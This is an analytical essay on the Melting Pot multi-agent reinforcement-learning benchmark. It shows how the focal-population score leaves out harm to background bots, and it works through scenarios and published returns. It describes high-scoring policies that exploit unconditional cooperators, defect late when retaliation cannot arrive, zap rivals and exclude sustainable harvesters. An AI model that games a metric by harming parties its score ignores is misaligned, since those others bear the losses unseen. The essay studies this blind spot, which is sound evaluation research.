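# Why Melting Pot's focal-population score misses harm to background players

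## How does Melting Pot score a group of agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment and each collects its own reward. Each agent's co-players are part of its environment, so a policy that works with one set of players may fail with another. The players' interests can also conflict. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Each car has an incentive to carry its own passenger as fast as possible, but this competition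 can clog the roads and slow everybody down. Researchers call this kind of conflict between what benefits the individual and what benefits the group a social dilemma.

The example comes from the announcement of Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds that DeepMind released in July 2021 to test how trained agents behave among co-players they have never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) give the technical account in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They note that researchers routinely test image classifiers on pictures left out of training, but that no multi-agent suite had made the equivalent test its main purpose. Melting Pot runs this test by leaving some co-players out of training.

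The first release had 21 games and about 85 test situations. The games were for two to sixteen players, and most had around eight. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and over 250 test situations, and Google DeepMind now lists over 256 test situations on the project's code page. Researchers still use the suite. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a contest built on it to study the social abilities of agent populations.

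### From training to test

A test begins with a substrate, which is the game world without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. Clean Up, one of the best known, puts seven players beside an orchard and a river. A player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. As it does, apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. A player can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard and gets no direct reward for cleaning. Players can also zap each other with a beam, which in this substrate removes the target from the game for 50 steps. An episode in the 2021 version lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a coloured image of the squares around it and has to discover everything else, including the rules.

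Developers first train a group of agents on the substrate. They may train for as long as they like and by any method, provided they keep the test co-players out of training. For the 2021 baseline results, Leibo and colleagues trained as many agents as the substrate has player slots, each for a billion steps. The test evaluates this trained group, which is called the focal population.

The evaluators then build a scenario by combining the substrate with a background population, a set of bots that the focal agents never met in training. They also fix the number of focal players, *m*, and background players, *n*, where *m* + *n* = *N*, the total number of players. They fill each of the *m* focal slots with a policy drawn independently at random from the focal population, and fill the other *n* slots from the bots. A developer therefore cannot arrange for one particular agent to do all the cleaning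 in Clean Up, because that agent may not be drawn, or may be drawn twice.

Now the players play. The focal agents do no further training during the test, although they can still react to what they have seen earlier in the episode. At the end, the evaluators add up each player's rewards and average the totals over the focal players alone:

$$R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

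Here $R_i$ is the total reward of player *i* in an episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks its expected value over the random draw of policies and the chance events of the game. The switch $c_i$ equals 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it is a bot. This quantity, the focal return, is Melting Pot's main score; the designers wanted one clearly interpretable number for comparing algorithms. Reversing the switch gives the matching quantity for the bots, the background return:

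$$R_{\text{background}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-c_i)\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The designers propose background return as a secondary metric, and it does not enter the main score. (The letters vary between sources. The appendix to the 2021 paper uses *m* for the number of background players, and the 2.0 report uses *N* for the number of focal ones.)

In the formal definition, Leibo and colleagues absorb the bots' policies into the rules of the game, which turns an *N*-player game into a smaller one for *m* players. The smaller game treats a bot blocking a corridor the same as a wall blocking it. The bots' actions can greatly affect the focal agents, and through them the score, but the bots' rewards are no longer a variable in the game.

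### Visitors, residents and copies

The number of players the score leaves out depends on how the slots are divided. In visitor mode the focal players are the minority, and these scenarios often test whether a newcomer can pick up the local conventions. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, sixteen players plant and eat berries, and each colour of berry ripens faster the more of it there is on the map. In one scenario of the 2021 version, four focal agents who earn double for red berries join twelve bots who persistently plant green. The focal agents do best by giving up on red and helping with the green crop. If they keep planting red, everyone is worse off, including them.

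In resident mode, the focal players are the majority, and scenarios usually test whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar players join them. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents play with three bots that eat apples and never clean, so the focal agents must keep the river clean for all seven. Some scenarios, which the 2021 paper calls "half-and-half", divide the slots evenly. A two-player game with one bot always has this split.

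The share of players whose rewards go uncounted differs widely between visitor and resident scenarios. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma substrate, some visitor scenarios place one focal agent among seven bots, so the score omits the rewards of seven of the eight players. Some resident scenarios have six focal agents and two bots, so the score omits only the two bots' rewards.

The 2021 release also has a universalization mode, which tests what happens if everybody behaves alike. The evaluators draw one policy from the focal population and put a copy of it in every slot. There are no bots, so there is no background return, and every player's reward counts towards the score. The mode was designed to diagnose failures. For example, in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players carry molecules around to keep two food-producing reactions running, one type of agent averaged between 139 and 178 in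 the scenarios with bots but 1.5 in universalization mode. Leibo and colleagues explain that some of its policies had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

The aims listed on Google DeepMind's code page no longer include universalization, and Agapiou and colleagues define only the visitor and resident modes. Version 2.0 instead added roles, which let players in the same game differ in what they see and can do, such as predators and prey or a parent and a child. A scenario can assign the focal agents to one role and the bots to another.

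### Where the bots come from

The bots are also trained with reinforcement learning. A designer decides what behaviour a scenario needs, trains bots to show it, and then tests each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, rejecting those that fail to do what their training rewarded.

The designer often trains the bots on a different reward because the substrate's own reward would not produce the desired behavior. In version 2.0, the pacifist bots in Commons Harvest: Open were penalized whenever they fired the zapping beam, and they learned never to fire it. The bots for Capture the Flag, a team game, received a reward of 25 for capturing the flag, 5 for picking up the enemy flag, and 1 for zapping an opponent.

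The designers used a more ingenious method for Commons Harvest: Partnership. The scenario needs a bot that guards one of two doors to an orchard and leaves half of the apples to its partner, and they knew from earlier work that agents of the time had great difficulty learning that kind of trust. They therefore penalised bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned not to cross it, so they behave like trustworthy partners without understanding partnership in general.

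Designers can also shape a bot's behaviour by choosing which agents it trains with. The aggressive bots in version 2.0's Territory games learned from the ordinary reward, but they trained alongside agents that received extra reward for zapping. Where no single reward would produce the intended behaviour, the designers trained a set of simple behaviours and combined them with a short script of if-then rules. One Clean Up bot made this way cleans only if other players are cleaning.

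The bots earn substitute rewards only during training. In the test, every player earns the substrate's own rewards, and the background return adds up those rewards for the bots. In Clean Up, the return counts apples eaten, regardless of what a bot was trained to pursue. A bot that spends its time at the river and seldom eats will therefore have a low return even among considerate co-players.

### From raw returns to a score between 0 and 1

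Substrates pay on very different scales, so a focal return of 30 may be excellent in one and dismal in another. To compare them, the designers rescale the results of each scenario between the worst and the best agent they ran on it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{focal}} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The agents in the 2021 comparison used three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method that version 2.0 calls ACB; V-MPO, then among the strongest on many single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for multi-agent games. Each algorithm had a selfish variant, in which an agent trained on its own reward. Except in purely competitive games, each also had a prosocial variant, in which an agent trained on the average reward of all players in training. That average includes the agent's training partners but not the test bots.

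Two agents provide rough limits for the score. The random agent picks its actions by chance. The exploiter is a selfish agent trained directly on one test scenario, including its bots, which the protocol forbids for all other agents. Because it can learn those particular bots' weaknesses during training, its return is used to estimate how much a focal player can earn in the scenario.

In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, for example, two players who meet earn 4 each if both have chosen stag. A player who has chosen hare earns 2 whatever the other has chosen, and a player who has chosen stag against hare earns nothing. In the 2021 results for the scenario where one focal agent visits seven stag-playing bots, random play earned 2.7 and the exploiter earned 65.9, with every other agent in between. Selfish A3C earned 34.2, so its score is (34.2 − 2.7) / (65.9 − 2.7), or about 0.50. Prosocial A3C earned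 20.9, so its score is about 0.29.

Exploiters and random play do not always mark the top and bottom of the scale. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding bots, the exploiters earned 0.0, because each pursued its own reward in a game where somebody has to clean. Prosocial V-MPO set the top of the scale with 28.4. Random play can also be a misleading baseline. In Coins, a two-player game, picking up a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2. Agapiou and colleagues found that random play did so badly there that all their trained agents looked strong by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In some cooking scenarios random play scored highest, because it kept out of the way of competent bots while the trained agents interfered with them.

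A normalised score is therefore relative to the other agents in the comparison, and it can shift when somebody adds a better or worse one. The published rankings have also changed, with V-MPO first on average in 2021 and ACB first in 2022, after the designers had changed both the agents and the scenarios. Rescaling cannot restore information that the average left out. Its only input from the agent under test is the focal return, so two agents with equal focal returns in a scenario get equal scores.

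### Two policies with the same score

As an invented example, suppose a substrate has five slots and pays 1 for each apple eaten. Two focal players visit three bots, so *m* = 2 and *n* = 3. Under the first policy, the focal players pick apples and leave the bots alone. Under the second, they zap any bot that comes near the trees. Zapping takes time, but more apples are left while the zapped bots are gone, and in this example the two effects cancel out. The figures are average returns over many episodes.

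| | Leave the bots alone | Zap the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Focal player 1 | 22 | 21 |
| Focal player 2 | 18 | 19 |
| Bot 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Bot 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Bot 3 | 13 | 0 |
| **Focal return** | **20** | **20** |
| **Background return** | **15** | **2** |

If random play earns 5 in this scenario and the exploiter earns 35, both policies score (20 − 5) / (35 − 5) = 0.5. But the five players eat a total of 85 apples under the first policy and 46 under the second. The bots account for the whole difference, each eating 13 fewer apples on average under the second policy.

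The zapping policy could even score higher than the policy that left the bots alone. If each focal player gathered one more apple under the zapping policy, its focal return would rise to 21 and its score to 0.53. The score also leaves out benefits to the bots. A third policy that doubled what the bots could gather, while the focal players still averaged 20 apples, would also score 0.5.

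## When does harming a background player lower the score?

In the invented orchard, zapping the bots left the score unchanged because the extra apples happened to make up for the time spent firing the beam. Usually the two sides will not balance. Let *G* be the reward that the focal players together gain directly from a harmful act, after subtracting what the act costs them in time, and let *L* be the reward that they together lose later because of it. With *m* focal players, the act changes the focal return by

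$$\Delta R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{G - L}{m}$$

and so it raises the score whenever *G* is greater than *L*. If the *n* bots together lose *H*, the background return falls by *H*/*n*, but *H* appears nowhere in the comparison. A bot could lose one apple or a hundred, and the focal return would be the same unless the loss somehow came back to the focal players and made *L* larger.

*L* includes the losses of every focal player, even those who had no part in the act. An agent can therefore gain from provoking the bots and still lower the score, because the other focal players may bear the losses. *L* also depends on how much of the episode remains, since the bots need time to respond.

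*L* is large in several version 2.0 scenarios. Depending on the substrate, the bots retaliate or stop doing useful work, the focal player loses a partner it needs, or the rules tie one player's reward to the other's.

### Retaliation in Coins

In Coins, two players move around a room where coins appear in random places. Each coin is equally likely to be either player's colour. A player gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

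Suppose that *r* coins appear per step and the players pick up all of them. If each takes only its own colour, each earns *r*/2 per step. If both take whatever is nearest, each still earns *r*/2 from the coins it picks up. But half of the coins each player takes are the other's colour, and each of those subtracts 2 from the other's reward. Each player therefore loses 2 × *r*/4 = *r*/2 per step, which leaves zero. This fits the returns that Agapiou and colleagues report, which are near zero when both players grab everything and large and positive when both hold back.

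One scenario pairs the focal player with a harsh reciprocator. This bot takes only its own colour until the focal player picks up a single mismatched coin, and then it collects coins of every colour for 100 steps. The mismatched coin earns the focal player 1. Each focal-coloured coin that the bot takes in return costs the focal player 2, plus the coin itself, worth 1, which the focal player could have collected. If the bot takes *k* such coins during the 100 steps, the focal player's balance is

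$$1 - 3k$$

If the bot finds one focal-coloured coin while punishing, the gain of 1 becomes a loss of 2, and if it finds four, the loss is 11. Taking the mismatched coin raises the focal score only if the bot finds, on average, fewer than one focal-coloured coin in every three punishments.

The bot loses 3 points from the first mismatched coin: the 2-point penalty and the 1 point it would have earned by picking up the coin itself. It would lose just as much in the scenario with a generous reciprocator, which changes its behaviour only after three mismatched coins within 150 steps. A focal player there can take two mismatched coins in every 150 steps without being punished. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal player does best in this scenario by keeping to its own colour. But by the rule they give, taking two mismatched coins per 150 steps would add 2 to its return, as long as it did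 not have to go out of its way for them. Each mismatched coin harms the bot equally in both scenarios, but taking it lowers the score in one and raises it in the other. The score depends on how strongly the bot reacts, which may have little to do with how much it loses.

Two more Coins scenarios make the reaction stronger. Their bots spend 50 or 75 steps prioritising the focal player's coins, even when this lowers their own reward, before collecting coins of every colour. This should raise *k*.

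None of the agents in the 2.0 tests cooperated in Coins. They had trained with one another and had never met a reciprocator, so the punishment could lower their scores but not change their behaviour. A scenario with a large *L* lowers a harmful policy's rank only after training has produced that policy.

### Lost work, lost partners and linked rewards

In Clean Up, some bots stop cleaning the river when other players free ride. One scenario puts six focal players with a bot that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. If the focal players all stay in the orchard, the bot stays there too and the apples stop growing. The bot loses apples, but the focal players bear most of the loss because they are six of the seven players. Zapping the bot while it cleans would also hurt the focal players, because it would take a cleaner away from the river for 50 steps.

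In the 2021 version of this scenario, the bot needed only one other cleaner, and the prosocial agents outscored the selfish agents, as one would hope. The prosocial agents earned between 124.9 and 250.5, and the selfish agents between 35.7 and 76.8. When the selfish agents played only with one another in this substrate, they had earned 0.0 because they had not learned to keep the river clean.

The feedback depends on how many bots there are and how they start. Another 2.0 scenario has two focal visitors and five bots that each wait until three other players are cleaning. Once these bots have started, each sees enough of the others cleaning to continue, so the visitors can eat for the rest of the episode without cleaning. In a different scenario, a single bot starts out cleaning and continues for at least 200 steps whatever the focal players do, so free riding doesn't lower their score until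 the bot stops.

In Coop Mining, the focal player needs the bot as a partner to mine gold. A player can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, but gold takes exactly two players, who must strike the same ore within three steps. Each then gets a reward of 8. The ore flashes after the first strike. If nobody joins in time, or too many players do, it returns to normal and gives no reward.

In one scenario, a lone focal player visits bots that mine only gold. If it ignores a flashing ore that no other bot reaches in time, it and the bot it would have helped each miss out on a reward of 8. The focal player comes out ahead only if it mines more than eight pieces of iron in the time helping would have taken.

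The feedback weakens when another focal player can take the bot's place. A second scenario has five focal players and one gold-mining bot. Two focal players who mine a piece of gold together gain 16 in total, which adds 3.2 to the focal return, compared with a gain of 8, or 1.6 on the return, when one of them mines it with the bot. So when two focal players are free to work together, the score is higher if they leave the bot without a partner. With five focal players, one is left over and has a reason to join the bot. With four or six, the bot could spend the whole episode striking gold alone, and the score would not fall.

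The rules of Daycare directly link the players' rewards. A parent and a child look for fruit on trees and shrubs. The parent can reach all the fruit and eat either of the two kinds. The child can pick only from shrubs and eat only one kind, and the parent cannot see which. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward for eating.

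Suppose a child bot finds no food without help, and a focal parent eats at a steady rate when nothing interrupts it. If the parent ignores the child, tantrums leave it only 200 of every 300 steps in which to eat, so it loses a third of its reward. If it feeds the child once every 200 steps, it avoids the tantrums and loses only the time spent feeding. Feeding therefore raises the parent's score as long as each feeding takes less than about 67 steps (a third of 200).

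A second fruit within the same 200 steps would benefit the child but add nothing to the parent's return. The highest-scoring parent here feeds the child just enough to prevent a tantrum. It scores higher than a parent that never helps, but a parent that feeds the child well gets no extra credit. In a scenario with a more independent child, Agapiou and colleagues recommend only limited help, for example when a tantrum is close.

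### When retaliation comes too late

The 2021 release had a harder test of retaliation, in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix. Eight players gather "cooperate" or "defect" resources and fire a beam at one another to start an encounter. The two players' rewards depend on what each is carrying. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

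In two scenarios, one focal agent visited seven "grim reciprocators". These bots cooperated until they had been defected against twice, then tried to defect in every remaining encounter. A hair-trigger version did so after one defection. The table gives the focal returns that Leibo and colleagues report. The last column is for universalization mode, in which copies of one policy fill all eight slots.

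| Agent | Grim reciprocators (two strikes) | Hair-trigger version (one strike) | Universalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish A3C | 52.3 | 32.9 | 7.1 |
| Selfish OPRE | 46.8 | 30.5 | 6.9 |
| Selfish V-MPO | 33.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |
| Prosocial A3C | 8.7 | 9.1 | 19.1 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 7.5 | 7.9 | 21.9 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 10.1 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| Exploiter | 60.8 | 36.8 | – |
| Random | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |

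The selfish agents earned several times as much as the prosocial ones from bots meant to punish defection. On the scale from 0 to 1, selfish A3C scored about 0.85 against the two-strike bots, and prosocial A3C scored about 0.07. The selfish agents earned 28% to 37% less when the bots retaliated after the first defection, but their lowest return in that scenario was still more than twice the highest prosocial return.

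The rules of the 2021 version slowed the punishment down. After an encounter, the player with the smaller reward left the game for 200 steps, a fifth of the episode, while the other stayed in play and kept its resources. A bot that had just lost to a defector therefore could not respond until it returned. Meanwhile the defector could go straight to the next cooperating bot. (When the bots did turn to defection they defected on everybody, so part of the retaliation fell on other bots.)

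A rough count shows how much this affected returns. An episode had about four rounds, with the players coming back at around the same time in each. Suppose a focal defector catches each of the seven bots once per round and always fires first, which keeps it in play when the rewards are equal. The two-strike bots still cooperate in the second round, so the defector earns 7 × 4 = 28 in each of the first two rounds. After that, both players defect in every encounter and the defector earns 7 per round, for a total of 70. Against the hair-trigger bots, it earns 28 in the first round and 7 in each of the other three, for a total of 49. No real agent would catch every bot, and the best returns in the table are somewhat lower, at 60.8 and 36.8 respectively.

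By the same count, a visitor that cooperated throughout would earn 7 × 3 = 21 per round, or 84 in total. So in theory, the retaliation was strong enough to make steady defection a mistake. But the prosocial agents earned far less than 84, and restraint alone doesn't explain their low returns, since they earned about twice as much among copies of themselves. Agapiou and colleagues describe a likely reason in a similar scenario: when most players collect "cooperate" resources, these run short, and a visitor trying to cooperate struggles to find any. The selfish agents ranked high partly because none of their rivals could cooperate well with these bots.

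Even a skilled cooperator would have had a reason to defect against the bots near the end. Leibo and colleagues advise the focal agent to cooperate until near the end of the episode and then defect, when the bots have no time left to retaliate. In the rough count, defecting only in the last round raises the focal player's total by 7, from 84 to 91. The seven bots lose 21 between them, and *L* is zero.

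Training added to the problem because all the agents discounted future reward by 1% per step. A loss 200 steps away counted for only about 13% of its size (0.99²⁰⁰) in training, but it counts in full in the score. An agent may therefore learn to take a quick gain even when the delayed punishment lowers its score.

Version 2.0 closed some of these gaps. Both players in an encounter now lose what they have collected and are removed from the game. They are removed for 50 steps in the eight-player game and 5 steps in the two-player game. After step 1,000, the episode has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each 100-step mark. Episodes last about 2,000 steps on average, and no player can tell which encounter will be the last. Version 2.0 also raised the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 5, which makes a single defection more tempting.

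In the two-player game, these rules leave plenty of time for retaliation. Trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in an episode. A focal player that defects on a hair-trigger bot in the first encounter gains 2, but then earns 1 instead of 3 in each later encounter, a loss of about 100.

A visitor can still gain by defecting on bots that tolerate a first defection. With seven two-strike bots, it could defect once on each and then cooperate, gaining 7 × 2 = 14 while the bots lost 7 × 3 = 21. For the same set-up in the game of Chicken, Agapiou and colleagues state that the focal player scores highest by playing aggressively once against each bot and then stopping. They advise against trying this in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because the player cannot know whether its partner will overlook one defection or none. A policy that always tries one defection would take that risk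 with unknown partners, but it would still gain in the scenarios where the bots tolerate it.

In the 2.0 results, prosocial agents did best on Prisoner's Dilemma, the reverse of the 2021 result with the grim reciprocators. Stronger feedback should produce this reversal, but it may have another cause. The designers changed the payoffs, the removal rule, the episode length and the agents all at once, and the new result is an average over all the game's scenarios.

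### What if everybody played like that?

Universalization reverses the 2021 ranking. The selfish agents earned about 7 and the prosocial ones 18 to 22, which is close to the 1 to 3 ratio between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The ranking also reverses in Chicken. When visiting grim reciprocators, selfish agents earned 24.6 to 30.1 and prosocial ones 15.6 to 17.7. In universalization mode, selfish agents earned 11.5 to 14.8 and prosocial ones 21.1 to 21.7. The mode works here because the agent is also subjected to its own behaviour, so the victims' losses count towards the score.

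A policy can pass this test and still harm strangers. An agent that cooperates with players who behave like copies of itself and defects on everybody else would look like a perfect cooperator among copies. Leibo and colleagues recommend something close to this for a scenario in which six focal agents meet two bots that always cooperate. The focal agents should defect on the bots, but identify them carefully to avoid defecting on one another. They can identify the bots because each player keeps its own colour for the whole episode.

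The universalization test can also fail a policy that harms nobody, as with the specialised agents in the chemistry game. Leibo and colleagues point out that developers could build the test into training, because it needs no bots. It would then no longer test how agents deal with anything new. At best, universalization can flag policies that exploit everyone alike, but it cannot measure what a focal population did to the bots it met.

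Version 2.0 dropped the mode, which removed even that warning. The closest substitute is resident mode. Most encounters there are between focal players, so an agent that defects on everybody lowers the focal score. In the 2021 scenario with six focal agents and two cooperating bots, the prosocial agents scored higher, at 11.9 to 13.8 against 10.7 to 10.8. An agent that defected only on the two bots would have avoided this penalty too.

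## Which harmful policies score well?

For most scenarios, Melting Pot's designers describe what a good focal player would do. These descriptions are advice on earning reward, not endorsements, and several of them recommend a policy that leaves the bots worse off. The harm comes about in different ways, and the focal players gain more from some of these policies than from others. (Purely competitive games, such as the suite's versions of rock-paper-scissors, are a separate matter, because there the rules make every gain somebody else's loss.)

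### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

The easiest target is a bot that cooperates whatever its partner does. It never retaliates, so anything a focal player gains by harming it counts fully toward the score. In the 2021 version of Prisoner's Dilemma, a focal player that defects on such a bot earns 4 instead of 3, and the bot earns 0 instead of 3. One scenario puts a single focal agent among seven of these bots. Leibo and colleagues write that a rational visitor's objective is to exploit them by collecting "defect" resources.

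Chicken has a similar scenario with seven "doves", bots that always give way. When two doves meet, each earns 3. When a "hawk" meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2. Two hawks earn nothing. Leibo and colleagues call hawk the correct policy for the visitor. The table gives the focal returns they report.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, seven cooperators | Chicken, seven doves |
|---|---|---|
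| Selfish A3C | 30.9 | 70.2 |
| Selfish OPRE | 28.2 | 72.4 |
| Selfish V-MPO | 21.3 | 76.7 |
| Prosocial A3C | 5.7 | 26.4 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 6.0 | 33.7 |
| Exploiter | 55.7 | 98.9 |
| Random | 1.9 | 3.9 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the selfish agents scored 0.36 to 0.54 in Prisoner's Dilemma, and the prosocial agents scored about 0.07. In Chicken, the selfish agents scored 0.70 to 0.77, and the prosocial agents scored 0.18 to 0.31.

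Prosocial A3C scored lower than selfish A3C more because it completed few encounters than because it gave up a point in each. Defecting on a cooperator yields 4 and cooperating with one yields 3, but selfish A3C earned more than five times as much, 30.9 against 5.7. Those returns correspond to about eight encounters for the selfish agents and two for the prosocial ones. As in the grim-reciprocator scenarios, a defector stayed in play after each cooperator it caught, whereas a cooperator had to leave if another cooperator zapped it. "Cooperate" resources probably also ran short.

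The two games also differ in how much damage the winning policy does. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the focal player gains 1 and the bot loses 3, so the pair's total falls from 6 to 4. In Chicken, the focal player gains 2 and the bot loses 1, so the total rises from 6 to 7. Someone who cared only about the total would object to the defector and approve of the hawk, but the focal return rises in both cases.

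Version 2.0 raised the reward for defecting on a cooperator in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma to 5. A focal player that defects on an unconditional cooperator in 50 encounters therefore earns 250 instead of 150, and the bot earns nothing instead of 150. Agapiou and colleagues call unconditional defection the optimal strategy there. They also recommend it for the Coins scenario in which the partner collects only coins of its own colour. If the focal player takes all the coins of its own colour and half of the bot's, its return is 50% higher than if it took only its own. The bot's return becomes negative, because it loses 2 for each of its coins that the focal player takes and earns only 1 for each coin it collects.

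As with the two-strike bots, though, a focal player does not know in advance what kind of partner it has. Agapiou and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to begin by cooperating, even where defecting would earn the most. The better an agent can tell what kind of partner it has, the less this uncertainty protects the bots.

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent based on the language model GPT-4 in four Melting Pot games, including all ten scenarios of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent writes down hypotheses about its partner's strategy, checks whether they predict the partner's next choices, and plans around the one that predicts best. It earned the highest reward of any agent in five of the ten scenarios, but OPRE, the reinforcement learning method from the 2.0 tests, did better overall. Cross and colleagues remark that fixed policies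 such as always defecting can earn high rewards in this game even though they don't depend on who the partner is. The paper compared agents by each agent's own reward, so a high result could come from exploiting a cooperator or from sustaining cooperation with a reciprocator.

Their agent also used defection to get two of the bots to cooperate. These bots defect at first, but switch to tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) once the focal player has punished them by defecting back. The agent punished them, waited for the switch, and then cooperated. Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 per encounter, compared with 1 if both keep defecting. Counting defections would therefore be a poor way to identify harmful agents.

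### Cooperating only with familiar players

Defecting on everybody becomes costly when most of the other players are focal too. The policy that Leibo and colleagues recommend for six focal agents and two cooperating bots, which is to defect on the bots alone, avoids that cost. Suppose that every player meets each of the other seven once, under the 2021 payoffs:

| Focal policy | Focal return | Background return |
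|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 21 | 21 |
| Defect only on the bots | 23 | 3 |
| Defect on everyone | 13 | 3 |

Defecting only on the bots raises the focal return by about 10% and cuts the bots' earnings by 86%. The focal gain looks small because only two of each focal player's seven encounters are with bots, whereas six of each bot's seven encounters are with focal players. As the minority gets smaller, each focal player gains less from exploiting it, and each of its members loses a larger share of their earnings.

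None of the 2021 agents appears to have found this policy. The prosocial agents earned 11.9 to 13.8 in this scenario, more than the selfish agents and more than the exploiter's 11.5. The exploiter had trained in this scenario with these two bots, so it could have learned to tell them apart. But each copy of it trained on its own reward, which gave it the same reason to defect on the other focal players as on the bots. Prosocial training has the opposite limitation, because it rewards cooperation with everyone present in training, and none of those players was an outsider whose reward did not count. A population would be more likely to learn this policy if it trained with outsiders present on the average reward of its own members, which is what the focal return measures.

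The selfish agents seem to have benefited from the bots. Selfish A3C scored 7.1 when it played only with its training partners and 10.7 when two cooperative bots replaced two of them. Prosocial A3C's score fell from 20.0 to 13.7, perhaps because the bots competed with it for the same resources.

Version 2.0 has a comparable scenario in Chicken, where five focal players meet three doves. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal players can score high by playing hawk, but this is true only if they play hawk against the bots and dove with one another. If everyone meets once, that strategy yields 27, while playing dove with everyone yields 21 and playing hawk with everyone yields 15. In the matching Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, seven focal players meet a single cooperator. Agapiou and colleagues omit the earlier recommendation to defect on it and write only that most of the return will depend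 on how well the focal players cooperate with one another. Defecting on the bot would still raise the focal return, from 21 to 23 if everyone meets once.

In another Melting Pot 2.0 scenario, an agent can treat strangers differently without exploiting them. Six focal players meet two bots that always defect, and the advised policy is to cooperate first and then defect only against players who have defected. This policy responds to what the other player has done, so it treats a stranger who cooperates the same way as a familiar player who does.

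The 2021 release also includes a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario in which four focal agents play with four bots that seek out partners they have seen collecting "cooperate" resources. Leibo and colleagues suggest tricking the bots into expecting defection, which keeps them away and leaves the focal agents free to cooperate with one another. The bots then miss encounters they might have profited from, even though the focal agents have not defected against anyone.

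### Removing rivals and shutting them out

In the Territory games, players claim walls by painting them, and each wall then gives its owner random rewards that average 0.01 per step. Zapping has much more severe effects here than in Clean Up. In version 2.0, a player hit twice is out for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become free to claim. A victim can retaliate only while it is still in the game, so a focal player that lands both hits first has little to fear from it.

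Two scenarios in Territory: Open involve bots that do nothing. In one, a single focal player faces eight of these bots. Agapiou and colleagues write that it is rational for the focal player to claim a very large share of the walls, or even all of them if it has already zapped its potential competitors. In the other, eight focal players share the map with one idle bot, and removing the bot leaves more territory for each focal player.

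Zapping these particular bots does not reduce their reward, because they claim no walls and would have earned nothing anyway. But a visitor that first checks whether its neighbours are idle gets the same score as one that zaps whoever is nearby. If the neighbours did paint walls, each of the second visitor's victims would lose everything it could have earned in the rest of the episode.

Some of the bots in Territory: Inside Out can lose reward to a focal player. In one scenario, a focal visitor joins four bots that claim territories of moderate size and mostly tolerate their neighbours. According to the scenario's description, the visitor can do well by claiming a large territory. Suppose it paints over ten of a neighbour's walls with 1,000 steps to go. New paint takes 25 steps to dry and yields no reward until then, so the visitor gains about 97.5 and the neighbour loses 100. Almost all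 of the visitor's gain comes from the neighbour. If the visitor gets in by destroying walls instead, those walls are lost to everyone. When four focal players have just one of these tolerant bots as a neighbour, Agapiou and colleagues recommend tolerating it in return.

Leibo and colleagues come closest to recommending the removal of a peaceful competitor in their description of the 2021 version of Territory: Open. Eight focal agents share the map with one bot that claims as much as it can but seldom fires its beam. They say that the right response is often to zap the bot early, "so it can't get in the way" while the others divide the map fairly. In that version, one hit removed a player for good, so a bot zapped at step 50 lost 95% of its episode. The selfish agents earned between 40.5 and 53.1 in this scenario, and the prosocial agents earned between 7.3 and 21.1. It is unclear from the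 returns how much of that difference came from zapping.

A player can benefit from removing another player even temporarily. In the Predator-Prey games, a predator gets no reward for eating another predator, but its victim is out of the game for 200 steps. Agapiou and colleagues note that a predator might do this to remove a competitor for the same prey.

### Who may enter the orchard?

Shutting a player out of an orchard is harder to judge. In Commons Harvest, an apple grows back only if there are others nearby. An empty spot refills after an average of 40 steps with at least three apples nearby, 200 steps with two, and 1,000 steps with one. With none, it stays empty, so a patch that players strip bare never recovers. A single empty spot in a well-kept patch can supply about 25 apples in 1,000 steps.

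In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms that one player can defend. Some of the bots in version 2.0 never zap anybody, but they eat until nothing is left. If a focal player lets them into a room, they get a quick meal and the apples there stop growing back. Keeping them out harms them, at least in the short run, because they lose that meal, but the apples keep growing, which preserves far more than the bots lose.

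That defence doesn't apply when the bots harvest sustainably. In one scenario of Commons Harvest: Partnership, two focal players start inside the orchard, and three more start outside with two bots. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that these bots act sustainably if they get in, "but it's better for the focal population if they can be excluded." Excluding them reserves the apples for players whose rewards count towards the focal score, without protecting the orchard.

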